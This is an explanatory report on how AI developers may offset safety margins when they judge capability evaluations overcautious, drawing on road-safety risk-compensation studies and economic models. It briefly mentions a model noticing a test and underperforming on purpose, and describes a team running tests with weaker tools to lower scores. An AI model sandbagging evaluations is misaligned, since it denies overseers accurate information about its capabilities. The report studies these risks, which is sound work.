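# Do safety evaluations seen as overcautious lead AI developers to use up the safety margin?

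## What a safety margin is and how it can be offset

A safety evaluation of an AI system is one or more tests used to judge whether the system could cause serious harm and what protection it needs. The judgement binds developers, the organisations that train AI models, and sometimes deployers, the organisations or people who use a model in a product or task. Evaluators rarely know exactly at what level a system becomes dangerous, so they often set the limit on its operation below their estimate of that level. The safety margin is the gap between the limit and the estimate. The margin delays releases and sometimes holds back a model that would have done no harm. The people affected may come to think the limit overcautious, and if they take more risk in response, they cancel part of the protection. The question here is how often this happens and how much protection is lost.

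Road safety researchers have long worried about a similar effect. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes Gibson and Crooks, who wrote in 1938 that better brakes do not by themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and leaves the same relative margin as before. Researchers now call this risk compensation, meaning that people take more risk because they feel better protected.

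Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is an example from AI. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy tying the tested capabilities of its strongest models to required safeguards. Google's policy uses capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection, such as the ability to give real help with a cyberattack. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert for each, low enough to go off if the model might reach the threshold before the next risk assessment. Google calls the gap between the alert and the threshold a "safety buffer".

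Suppose a developer believes that models become dangerous at a score of 80 on some test and sets the alert at 60, leaving a margin of 20 points. The team training the model thinks that danger begins at 95, so it sees a margin of 35 points, 15 of them unnecessary. Those 15 points are the evaluation's perceived conservatism, which is how far the people bound by it believe it overstates the risk, whether or not they are right. The team could present evidence and ask for a higher alert, or it could ignore the alert. It could also comply with the alert but change a condition that was assumed when the alert was set at 60, for example by training for longer between tests, or by running the test with weaker tools so that the model scores 58.

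### Where caution enters an evaluation

Most evaluations for severe risks measure what a model can do. A policy then ties the result to an action through what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as "if-then commitments", under which the developer takes a specified step if a model reaches a predefined threshold. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists question sets, simulations, red-teaming (in which testers attack the system as an adversary would) and human uplift studies (which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task) as evaluation methods. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone covers threat modelling, assessment against two kinds of threshold, outside testing, and the possibility that the model notices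 the test and underperforms on purpose.

Caution can enter at several points, most visibly in the early trigger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain the reasoning for it in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Testers look for "precursor capabilities", weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and the gap between the two gives the developer time to act. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the gap is reliable. It may be narrower than expected, or the precursor and the dangerous ability may arrive together, in which case the trigger gives the developer no advance warning.

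Testers also have to allow for abilities they failed to draw out. Failing a task is much weaker evidence of inability than completing it is of ability, because better tools or more attempts might have changed the result. Barnett and Thiergart give an older example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of a common type on a security benchmark. When another group gave the same model better tooling, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several. A cautious tester who sees 5% therefore plans for a much higher figure, which looks like exaggeration to an engineer who takes the 5% at face value.

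Assumptions about the adversary can also add caution. Google reasons that its evaluations need "conservatism" because other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own assessors do. Someone who does not share that worry will see little point in the caution. For the risk that models speed up AI research, however, Google expects no outside group to try much harder than it does, so it also relies on evidence of its own progress.

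Finally, a developer can apply safeguards before anyone has confirmed the danger. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, write that Google applies protections before models reach its critical thresholds. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels". According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this tier triggers assessment and protective measures when a risk is significant but not yet critical. Uncertainty alone can be enough to trigger such measures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced during 2025 either that new models had triggered early warnings or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. A developer may also limit who gets the model. In September 2026, Digital Journal's *Google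 restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the fullest explanation of what a safety margin is for. Developers who sign it must include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must take account of three sources of error: the model may improve after the test, the test may have missed something, and the safeguards may fail. Signatories must also describe their margins to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. Such a margin allows for errors whose size nobody knows beforehand, so it looks wasteful when the errors turn out to be small.

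A conservative evaluation is designed to overstate risk rather than understate it when the evidence is uncertain. It misses fewer real dangers than a neutral evaluation would, but produces more false alarms (warnings, blocks or failed tests where there was no danger). These false alarms persuade people that the limit is too low.

### Feeling protected and finding the limit too strict

Two different beliefs can lead someone to use up a safety margin. One is that they are protected and can therefore take more risk. In a 2000 lecture to the Fifth World Conference on Injury Prevention and Control, Hedlund described the risk compensation hypothesis as the idea that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. The economist Sam Peltzman had argued in 1975 that this behavior could be rational. As Vrolix explains the argument, a safety device makes fast driving less risky, so drivers do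 more of it, just as buyers usually buy more of a good when its price falls. Trammell (2024), in *notes on risk compensation*, suggests an AI parallel: training a model on human feedback makes it more reliable, which may make some developers comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would.

The other belief is that a limit is too strict, so it can be exceeded. Someone who holds it doubts the danger, or doubts that it starts where the evaluator drew the line. A driver who treats a speed limit of 50 as 65 holds this belief, whereas one who speeds up because the brakes are good feels protected by a safeguard.

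The difference matters when designing an evaluation, because different things affect the two beliefs. Proof that a safeguard works well will make people feel more protected, but it has no effect on someone who thinks the safeguard is unnecessary. Safeguards also differ in how visible they are. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) observes that drivers can hardly react to reinforcing beams inside a car door, since most don't know the beams are there. A development team, however, is bound to notice a threshold that stops its release.

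In practice, a team can hold both beliefs at once. The team that puts the danger at 95 may think the limit is too strict and also rely on the margin for protection, reasoning that a score of 65 is harmless with so much room to spare.

Most of the evidence concerns people who feel protected, namely drivers with belts, airbags or better brakes, so it doesn't automatically apply to developers who think an evaluation is overcautious. The closest link between the two cases is an exchange in the comments under Trammell's notes. A commenter objected that AI developers and safety researchers differ less in what they want than in how large they think the risk is. Trammell replied that the logic of compensation stays much the same if one side merely thinks every risk is proportionally smaller, but would change if the two sides disagreed about how much extra safety work helps. This is some reason to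 expect a sceptical team to respond to new protection roughly as a worried one would. But in Trammell's model the developer chooses freely how far to push capability and no evaluator sets a limit, so the reply doesn't settle whether a sceptical team would exceed one.

### What counts as offsetting

From here on, "offsetting" means any change in behaviour that cancels part of a safeguard's benefit, whether people make it because they feel protected or because they think the safeguard is excessive.

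Offsetting is easy to confuse with recalibration, which means lowering a safeguard because new evidence has already shown that it was stricter than its stated purpose required. In the earlier example, the alert was set at 60, 20 points below the score at which danger was thought to begin. Suppose outside specialists test the model and find that scores around 80 give an attacker no real help and that danger begins near 95. The developer can then move the alert to 75, which gives the team the room it wanted and keeps the margin at 20 points. If the team instead moves the alert to 75 on a hunch, the margin shrinks from 20 points to 5 on the best available evidence, even though the model and the new alert score are the same in both cases.

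Developers' policies have sometimes anticipated recalibration. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier policy of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on capabilities that might call for a higher standard of protection. The policy allowed that by the time models reached those capabilities, there might be evidence "that such a standard is not necessary", for instance because the same abilities also help defenders. Evidence can also justify more caution, and Google reserves the right to adjust its alerts if progress is so fast that the buffer is no longer enough. The most useful provision for an outsider trying to tell recalibration from offsetting is probably the requirement in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that every update to a signatory's framework come with a dated changelog explaining how and why it changed. A changelog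 doesn't guarantee that the reasons are good, but it allows the AI Office to check them.

Breaking rules and offsetting a safety margin can overlap, but they are different. A team that skips a required test because of a deadline has broken a rule, whatever it thinks of the test, and a team that files a form late may have broken one without reducing safety. A team that trains for longer between tests may have used up part of the margin without breaking any rule, and an auditor who looks only for violations will miss that. When rules are broken and nothing visibly goes wrong, people can gradually come to accept the breaches, which is known as normalization of deviance.

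Trammell reserves the term "crowding out" for a developer that does less safety work of its own because others are doing more, and "risk compensation" for one that pushes capability further because the system has become safer. For example, if a government institute starts testing models for dangerous biology and a developer then cuts its own biology testers, crowding out has offset some of the institute's contribution, even though the developer hasn't built anything more dangerous. A rule that sets a minimum testing effort for the developer would address crowding out, but it would do little about a developer that keeps all its testers and trains a riskier model.

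### The offset share

To say how much protection is lost, one needs a number. The offset share is the fraction of a safeguard's expected benefit that disappears through changed behaviour. Evans supplies the arithmetic, in a formula for traffic measures:

actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers would predict if nobody changed their behavior. The term *f* stands for people's reaction, and the offset share is −*f*.

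Suppose harm is at 100 on some index before a safeguard is introduced, and is expected to fall to 70 if behaviour stays the same. The expected benefit is 30. If harm falls only to 85, the actual benefit is 15, half of what was expected, so *f* is −0.5 and the offset share is 50%. The other cases are calculated in the same way.

| Harm observed (100 before, 70 expected) | Benefit obtained | Offset share | Meaning |
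|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0% | The safeguard delivers all it promised |
| 85 | 15 | 50% | Half the benefit is lost |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | People are no safer than before |
| 106 | −6 | 120% | The safeguard has backfired |

The share can also fall below zero, if a safeguard reminds people of the danger and they take more care than before.

In the row with an offset share of 50%, harm is still 15 points lower than before the safeguard. Vrolix likewise notes that Peltzman's theory does not imply that drivers end up at greater risk than they started with. People would have been better off without the safeguard only if the offset share were above 100%, which does happen. Evans cites a five-year study of pedestrian crossings in which cars struck about twice as many pedestrians at painted crosswalks as at unpainted ones, relative to the number of people crossing.

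An index of 85 does not reveal its cause, which might be compensation, impatience with the limit, crowding out, or engineers having promised too much. Evans therefore avoids the term "risk compensation" and prefers "human behavior feedback", because one should record what people did before trying to explain it. Evans also thought the traffic data were generally too uncertain to yield exact values of *f*. The difficulty is worse with frontier AI, since the harms in question are rare or have never happened, so nobody can calculate the index from accident records.

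An evaluator can sometimes measure the margin itself. Evans describes an experiment, run with Herman in 1976, in which drivers waiting at a junction on a private road judged the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters set the waiting car to accelerate either normally or sluggishly. The better acceleration added 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but drivers then accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so they used up 74% of the added margin and kept 0.13 seconds. A 74% loss of margin need not mean a 74% loss of benefit in injuries prevented, because the last tenth of a second before a collision may matter more than all the others. The same caution applies to margins measured in points on a capability test.

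## Predicting how strongly people will respond

Evans and Herman could alter the car and measure how much of an added margin drivers used up, but someone who designs an AI evaluation has to predict the response beforehand. The quickest way is to check four conditions that Hedlund set out in the 2000 lecture for judging whether road users will compensate for a safety measure. As Vrolix summarises them, people compensate only if they notice the measure (visibility), it affects them (effect), they have a reason to change their behaviour (motivation) and they are free to change it (control).

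Hedlund worded each of the four conditions as a rule about when people will not compensate, so one failed condition is enough to predict little offsetting. If all four hold, offsetting is likely, but its size is still uncertain.

The conditions apply somewhat differently to an evaluation that people find overcautious. A driver notices a device, whereas a development team has to notice the caution, meaning the distance between the alert and the danger. A published buffer of 20 points is easy to see and discount, but a pessimistic assumption inside a scoring rule may add just as much caution without anyone on the team knowing how much. The effect also varies, since a test that runs alongside training barely affects the team's work until it triggers, while one that delays every release is a constant irritation. A company that earns more from a stronger model or an earlier launch rarely lacks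 the motivation to use up the margin.

Control varies most from one evaluation to another. Hedlund observed that traffic laws control drivers only nominally, because the police don't enforce most of them rigorously. A developer that writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides when to repeat them has at least as much freedom as those drivers. If an outside body runs the tests and can stop a release, a team that thinks the limit is absurd may still have little room to act on that opinion.

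Vrolix also reports a longer list by the Norwegian road safety researcher Rune Elvik, which adds two useful predictions. People respond more to measures that make an accident less likely, such as antilock brakes, than to measures that make it less severe, such as airbags. They also respond more if they had already adapted to the risk that the measure reduces. For example, when a narrow road is widened, the drivers who speed up will be those who had slowed down because it was narrow.

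### A fixed target or a price

Two older theories try to explain how large the response will be. Wilde (1982) argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the target level of risk, which is the amount of risk people accept in exchange for what an activity gives them. If they perceive less risk than their target, they take more risk until the two match. *Accident Models* (2011), the entry on Wilde's theory in the International Labour Organization's safety encyclopaedia, gives the example of a new cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette. Smokers who care about their health as much as before smoke twice as many, so each smoker's risk stays the same and the offset share is 100%.

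The entry compares the process to a thermostat. A draught or a slow boiler makes the temperature swing, but over time the average returns to the setting unless the thermometer is faulty. If the thermometer always reads too high, the house stays colder than its owner intended. Similarly, people's actual risk can differ permanently from their target only if they consistently misjudge the risk. A conservative evaluation is like a thermometer deliberately set to read high. A developer that trusts such an evaluation ends up safer than it intended, and on Wilde's theory it gives up the extra safety once it learns to correct the reading.

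Swedish drivers overestimated a risk and then corrected themselves when the country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, but Vrolix reports that accident rates were back at their previous levels within a year. The ILO Encyclopaedia attributes this to drivers finding out that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought. Those drivers could learn from daily experience, but a developer worried about a rare catastrophe has almost no experience to learn from. Several years without one may therefore persuade its staff that an evaluation is overcautious, even though they have learned very little about whether it is.

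Vrolix notes two common criticisms of Wilde's theory. Wilde did not explain in detail how people set their target level of risk or how to measure it, and the theory concerns whole populations of drivers, so it does not transfer easily to individuals. The first problem makes the theory hard to test, because if accidents fall permanently after a new safety measure, a defender can always reply that the measure must have lowered the target.

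Peltzman's theory, by contrast, does not fix the size of the response. It treats risk as the price of what Peltzman called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and so on, and a safer car lowers that price. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter in an open textbook, works through an example with deliberately unrealistic numbers. Intensity equals the car's safety features multiplied by the accident risk that the driver accepts:

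intensity = safety features × accident risk

The driver in the example wants to maximize (1 − accident risk) × intensity. With safety features at 1, the best choice is an intensity of 0.5, which gives a risk of 50%. If the safety features double, an engineer who assumes unchanged driving expects the risk to fall to 25%. But the driver doubles the intensity to 1, so the risk stays at 50%.

This complete offset results from the preferences assumed in the textbook's example. The driver now gives up less safety for each increase in intensity, which is a reason to drive more intensely and accept more risk. But the driver is also better off overall and can take some of that gain as extra safety. In the example, these two effects on risk cancel exactly. With other preferences, the second effect can be stronger, so that part of the safety gain remains. The chapter therefore concludes that only data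 can show how large the offset is.

Peltzman's data from 1975 pointed to a nearly complete offset. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "primitive" but said that critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the magnitude. He also remarked that regulation forbids people to do what they want without removing the incentive to do it. This fits an overcautious limit better than a seat belt, because a team that doubts the danger has as much incentive as anyone else to go further and less fear holding it back.

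The two theories lead to similar practical advice. Wilde thought that people's target level of risk responds to incentives, and the ILO Encyclopaedia lists four ways to lower it, all of which make risky choices less attractive or safe ones more attractive. An economist who followed Peltzman would recommend much the same. Wilde and Peltzman disagree about measures that make an activity safer without changing incentives. Wilde expects these to have no lasting benefit, while Peltzman expects them to achieve somewhere between none and all of their intended benefit.

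### One developer choosing how far to go

Trammell's notes apply the price argument to AI in a model simple enough to solve by hand. People outside the company first do some amount of safety work, *S*. A single developer then chooses *C*, an index of how capable its AI is or how widely it deploys it. The result is either a catastrophe or survival, and

probability of survival = exp(−*C*/*S*)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. More capability lowers the chance of survival and more safety work raises it. Doubling both leaves it unchanged.

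The developer's payoff is 0 in a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if all goes well. The constant *k* is the value, to the developer, of a world without the AI compared with the catastrophe. It is positive if the people at the company would rather have no AI than a disaster, which Trammell thinks is the more typical case. The developer therefore wants to maximise

expected payoff = exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

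At the best choice, a little more capability must bring exactly as much gain as loss. Setting the derivative with respect to *C* to zero gives (*C* + *k*)/*S* = 1, and so

*C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is smaller than *k*, the developer builds nothing and survival is certain. Otherwise, substituting the best choice into the first formula gives a survival probability of exp(−1 + *k*/*S*). When *k* is zero, this is about 37% for any value of *S*, so the developer turns all the added safety into capability, as the driver in the textbook did.

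When *k* is positive, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. The table shows this for *k* = 4, a value picked only for illustration. The last column adds a ceiling, which Trammell discusses later in the notes.

| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen *C* | Survival | Survival if *C* cannot exceed 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 6 | 55% | 55% |
| 20 | 16 | 45% | 74% |
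| 40 | 36 | 41% | 86% |

When *S* rises from 5 to 10, survival would rise from 82% to 90% if the developer kept *C* at 1. Instead, the developer raises *C* to 6, and survival falls to 55%.

A developer with a tolerable alternative has something to lose, so it prefers to build little or nothing while the technology is very dangerous. As safety improves, the expected benefit of building grows and the alternative matters less by comparison, so the developer behaves increasingly like one with nothing to fall back on. Trammell uses aviation as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

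Aviation also shows where the effect stops. After aeroplanes had become safe enough for general use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly. In the model, this is a ceiling on *C*. Once the developer reaches it, the developer can't convert more safety into more capability, so survival rises with every further improvement, as in the lower rows of the last column. Survival therefore falls at first and then recovers as *S* grows. Trammell doubts that the switch would be as abrupt as in the formula and expects a little compensation to remain even near the ceiling.

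A commenter pointed out that the exponential formula makes every useful AI at least slightly dangerous, although some uses clearly pose no threat of catastrophe. Trammell replied with a different formula, 1 − *C*²/*S*, in which small amounts of capability carry almost no risk. With *k* at zero, the developer again offsets the entire safety gain, and survival stays at two thirds whatever the value of *S*. The conclusion does require safety work to let a developer go further at every level of capability. Work that makes modest systems safer but does nothing for the most powerful ones would mostly raise survival. Trammell recommends looking for such work if compensation is the worry.

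Compensation on this scale requires developers to be holding back a great deal for safety, and the main objection in the comments came from a commenter who saw no sign that they were. A company that is already going as fast as it can has no restraint to relax, so safety work makes it safer. This is Elvik's point about drivers who never slowed down. Trammell largely agreed, but expected restraint to grow, and compensation with it, once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. That exchange took place in 2024, and in September 2026 Google showed the kind of restraint the commenter had found missing, at least for one model, when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public. Trammell took no position on how large the effect is for AI, and thought that compensation is usually only partial, in part because developers need time to respond.

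### When the developer knows that the evaluator is cautious

In the basic model, the developer knows how safe its technology is. Trammell also considers a developer that is wrong about this, for example one that believes twice as much safety work has been done as actually has. This developer chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k* and takes more risk than it intends. Vrolix reports that the psychologist Klebelsberg made a similar point about roads: safety declines when people's sense of safety grows by more than their actual safety.

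People can also underestimate how effective safety work is, and Trammell advises choosing work that others underestimate. A conservative evaluation leads to such an underestimate if the developer takes it at face value. Trammell does not work out what happens when the developer knows that the evaluator has understated safety. This report applies the model to that case below, using numbers that are illustrations, not estimates.

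Suppose the true value of *S* is 10 and *k* is 4. A cautious evaluator reports 8. The developer forms its own belief about *S* and subtracts 4 to choose *C*. The survival probability is then exp(−*C*/10), because the true *S* is still 10. Had the evaluator reported 10 and the developer believed it, *C* would have been 6 and survival 55%. The offset share in the last column is the share of the improvement over 55% that the developer cancels by discounting the report.

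| How the developer reads a report of 8 | Value of *S* it acts on | *C* | Survival | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | 8 | 4 | 67% | 0% |
| Corrects for half of the caution | 9 | 5 | 61% | 52% |
| Corrects for all of it | 10 | 6 | 55% | 100% |
| Corrects for too much | 12 | 8 | 45% | 182% |

A developer that knows exactly how cautious the evaluator is removes the whole safety margin, even when it acts in good faith and makes no mistake. In the last row, the developer believes the evaluator understates safety by a third when the true figure is a fifth, and it ends up ten percentage points worse off than if it had trusted an unbiased report. The outcome here therefore depends more on how cautious the developer thinks the evaluator is than on how cautious the evaluator actually is.

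The comparison in the last row assumes that the developer would have believed an unbiased report. Some developers might inflate any evaluator's figure by half, cautious or not. Such a developer would read an unbiased 10 as 15, choose *C* = 11 and survive with a probability of 33%, so it would still do better with the cautious report. Caution backfires only if it causes the distrust, for example because staff have seen many false alarms. An evaluator should therefore find out whether people distrust its evaluation in particular or evaluations in general.

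The developer has little incentive to get the correction right. Its expected payoff, calculated with the true value of *S*, is 5.36 if it takes the report at face value, 5.49 if it corrects perfectly and 5.39 if it corrects too much. Either error lowers its payoff by about 2%, although the chance of survival differs by 22 percentage points between them. The loss is small because, near the best choice, the benefit to the developer of extra capability almost offsets the harm from extra risk. The difference is much larger for anyone who cares more about survival and less about capability than the developer does.

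Two changes to the set-up would alter the result. If the developer can't build anything above *C* = 3, it builds at that level under all four readings and has a 74% chance of surviving, so the evaluator's caution doesn't help and the developer doesn't offset it. If an enforced rule held *C* at 4, the chance of survival would be 67% whatever the developer believed about the evaluator. The calculation treats the evaluation as advice, and how realistic that is depends on Hedlund's condition of control. Trammell also mentions a policy that both improves safety and caps capability as a way around compensation.

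None of these quantities has a unit that anyone could measure in a real company, so only the order of the rows, not the percentages, applies to real companies.

### Several developers in competition

A company with rivals has a further reason to use up a safety margin. The safety-performance tradeoff model, which Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) made into an interactive tool in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, describes companies competing to build a risky technology. In the model, there is a limit to the performance each company can reach at a given level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, if it avoids disaster, and a better chance of beating its rivals.

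Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, describes how competition can cancel the entire benefit of a breakthrough that makes AI systems safer at little cost. If performance stayed the same, every company's system would be safer. But each company can use the breakthrough to build a stronger, riskier system, and each knows that its rivals can do the same. The systems released some years later can therefore be as dangerous as those before the breakthrough.

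The exception is at a "performance boundary", where more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already operate there, in which case any safety improvement reduces risk. Fairly cautious companies operate well below it and can still increase performance. For them, small safety improvements may encourage recklessness, and only the largest are sure to make the outcome safer. This prediction matches Trammell's ceiling, which also implies that the developers who hold back most could give up the most caution.

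The two models differ on how often safety work makes things worse overall. Trammell thinks it typically will if the developer has a tolerable alternative and is far from its ceiling. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because in its model the result requires both a particular rule for deciding who wins and a safety improvement that works equally well at all levels of performance. The second condition always holds in Trammell's formula, where doubling *S* allows the developer to double *C* at the same risk. Real safety techniques may well stop working on stronger systems, so an offset share above 100% seems less likely than Trammell's formula alone would suggest. This argument about safety techniques does not apply to the over-correction in the last row of the table, which is an error of belief.

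Competition also makes differences of opinion more dangerous. The commenter who doubted that developers were holding back added that a world of cautious developers would be safest if they agreed about the risk, because otherwise the one that expects the least danger will press ahead. Suppose three companies receive the same report of 8 and act on values of 8, 10 and 12. The average correction is exactly right, but the third company builds the riskiest system, and its rivals may feel forced to follow. An evaluator who knows only what developers think of an evaluation on average will underestimate the response.

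In these models a company responds by choosing a riskier system, but it could also cut its safety spending. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) include that choice in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, each competitor divides a budget between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. Jensen and colleagues compute the equilibria, in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own split, and study how the price of computing power changes spending on safety. In such a model, an evaluation that requires expensive computation could affect safety through the budget even if it didn't change anyone's beliefs about risk.

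### A limited safety budget

In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can find techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to accept a greater loss.

Under the model, offsetting may occur even if developers become no more willing to take risks. Suppose a developer will tolerate a total of ten weeks of delay a year for safety. If false alarms from one evaluation use up seven of them, three are left for security, monitoring and every other test. The developer has kept to the strict limit but has become less safe elsewhere. How much protection it loses depends on how it would otherwise have used the seven weeks. Evaluators who check only compliance with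 their own test would miss the loss.

Redwood Research describes two situations in which this way of thinking works. In one, a "rushed reasonable developer" shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is under pressure, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. It picks the measures that add the most safety for the resources they use, and it may put more resources into safety if its lead grows, much as Peltzman's driver might use part of a gain to stay safe. In the other, the developer worries less about the risk, but people with some influence, such as valuable employees who could quit, can win concessions that don't burden the developer beyond a certain point. If the disagreement is only about how likely the danger is, Redwood Research recommends producing evidence that would convince the developer. The same remedy applies when a team wrongly thinks an evaluation is overcautious.

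The model fails when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff whose beliefs differ from those of the people designing the safeguards. The developer then tries to satisfy that audience and may choose measures with little regard for how much they reduce risk. The idea of a safety budget is no longer useful, because the developer will adopt a measure that looks good and reject a less burdensome one that works better.

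This changes how one should expect a strict limit to fail. Redwood Research expects AI companies to take risks that regulators would consider insane if they agreed about how high the risks were. So if the law required a company to show that its risk was below some threshold, Redwood Research would sooner suspect that the risk assessment was inaccurate than that the threshold was too lax. A developer under such a rule might never ask for a higher alert. It might instead run the test with weaker tools, as the team in the earlier example did to get a score of 58, and report that the whole margin remains.

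## Checking the prediction against road safety

Roads are a good test of these predictions because governments have introduced safety devices and limits for millions of drivers, and police have recorded the crashes. Most of the studies are about drivers who feel protected, but a few are about drivers who think a speed limit is too low.

### Peltzman's estimate and the reanalyses

Peltzman's 1975 study examined car safety standards that the United States made compulsory in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Peltzman had a research assistant estimate what the death rate would have been without the standards, and the actual rate was about the same. Peltzman later explained that there were more accidents but they did less harm, so the number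 of drivers killed did not change. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the study's most confident conclusion, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". This would be an offset share of about 100%.

The measured offset depends on the estimate of deaths without the standards. Suppose engineers expect the standards to cut deaths by 20%, and the researcher predicts 100 deaths without them and observes 100 with them. The offset looks complete. If the correct prediction was 110, the standards prevented 10 deaths instead of the expected 22, and the offset share is 55%. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* attacked this part of the work. It reconstructed Peltzman's time-series equations and showed that they were unstable and therefore useless for prediction. Peltzman's comparisons across places also conflicted with those equations on important factors.

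Most later estimates of offsetting were lower. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefit of the safety devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978 and linked the standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom riskier driving would be expected to endanger.

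Vrolix reports that Garbacz later studied seat belt use in the United States and New Zealand and found signs of offsetting in both. Garbacz reached opposite conclusions from different data, so the choice of data and method probably matters a great deal.

### Seat belt laws

Seat belts protect the people wearing them but do nothing directly for pedestrians, so if belted drivers become careless, more people outside cars should die. Several early studies found such an increase. Britain made belts compulsory in January 1983, and Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause because other things had changed too.

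William Evans and John Graham (not the Evans discussed earlier, a traffic researcher) pooled data from 50 American states for 1975 to 1987. According to Vrolix, they found that belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. But in states with weaker enforcement, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%. With about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people dying each year, an 8% fall in occupant deaths means 2,800 fewer deaths, and a 9% rise in other deaths means 450 more. If the laws caused both changes, the offset share was about 16%, far from Peltzman's 100%.

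Cohen and Einav doubted even that much in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They used data on actual belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997. People may buckle up because the roads around them are dangerous, which would make belt use and deaths rise together even if belts make nobody careless. To deal with this, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, then counted only the part of belt use that the laws could explain. The table converts their results into the change in deaths when belt use rises by a tenth.

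| Comparison | Car occupants | People outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Within each state over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Within each state, using only the effect of the laws | −1.3% | −0.4%, not distinguishable from zero |

There is no reason to trust the figure that earlier researchers took as evidence of careless driving, because the first row beside it would mean that seat belts kill the people who wear them, which nobody believes.

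The result is not distinguishable from zero, but some offsetting is still possible. At the upper end of the 95% range, a rise of a tenth in belt use would increase deaths outside cars by about 2%, or 100 people a year. The same rise would save roughly 465 occupants, so the added deaths could offset at most about a fifth of the lives saved.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. The federal government expected 5,536. The gap is more likely due to an overly high forecast than to changed driving. If changed driving explained all of it, the offset would be much larger, between 46% and 73% of the forecast savings. But drivers who had become that much more reckless should have killed more pedestrians, and there is no clear sign that they did.

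In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, again with no clear effect on deaths outside cars. However, in three of four estimates that gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in states that had moved from weaker to stronger enforcement, so a small offset remains possible.

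Observations of driving support the same conclusion. When Newfoundland began to enforce a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%. Speeds, following distances and behaviour at junctions changed about as much as they did in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways.

Yet some individuals do respond. Streff and Geller (1988) had people drive go-karts around a track with or without a belt, then had half of them switch. The belted group drove no faster than the unbelted group, but people who began without a belt and then put one on sped up more than people who had worn one throughout. The effect did not show up between the groups because those drivers had experienced only one condition, whereas those who switched felt the difference. Vrolix also describes a Dutch experiment by Janssen (1994) in which people who normally went without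 belts drove faster on a motorway when they had to wear them. In a follow-up, new wearers were still driving faster and tended to follow other cars more closely.

These experiments are compatible with the national figures. The American laws raised belt use by 11 to 22 percentage points, so at most about a fifth of drivers changed their habits. If each of them became 5% more dangerous to pedestrians, pedestrian deaths would rise by about 1%, too little for a study of state death rates to detect. Similarly, a strong reaction among the few developers whose work an evaluation has just begun to restrict may not show up in an average across many developers.

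### Anti-lock brakes and airbags
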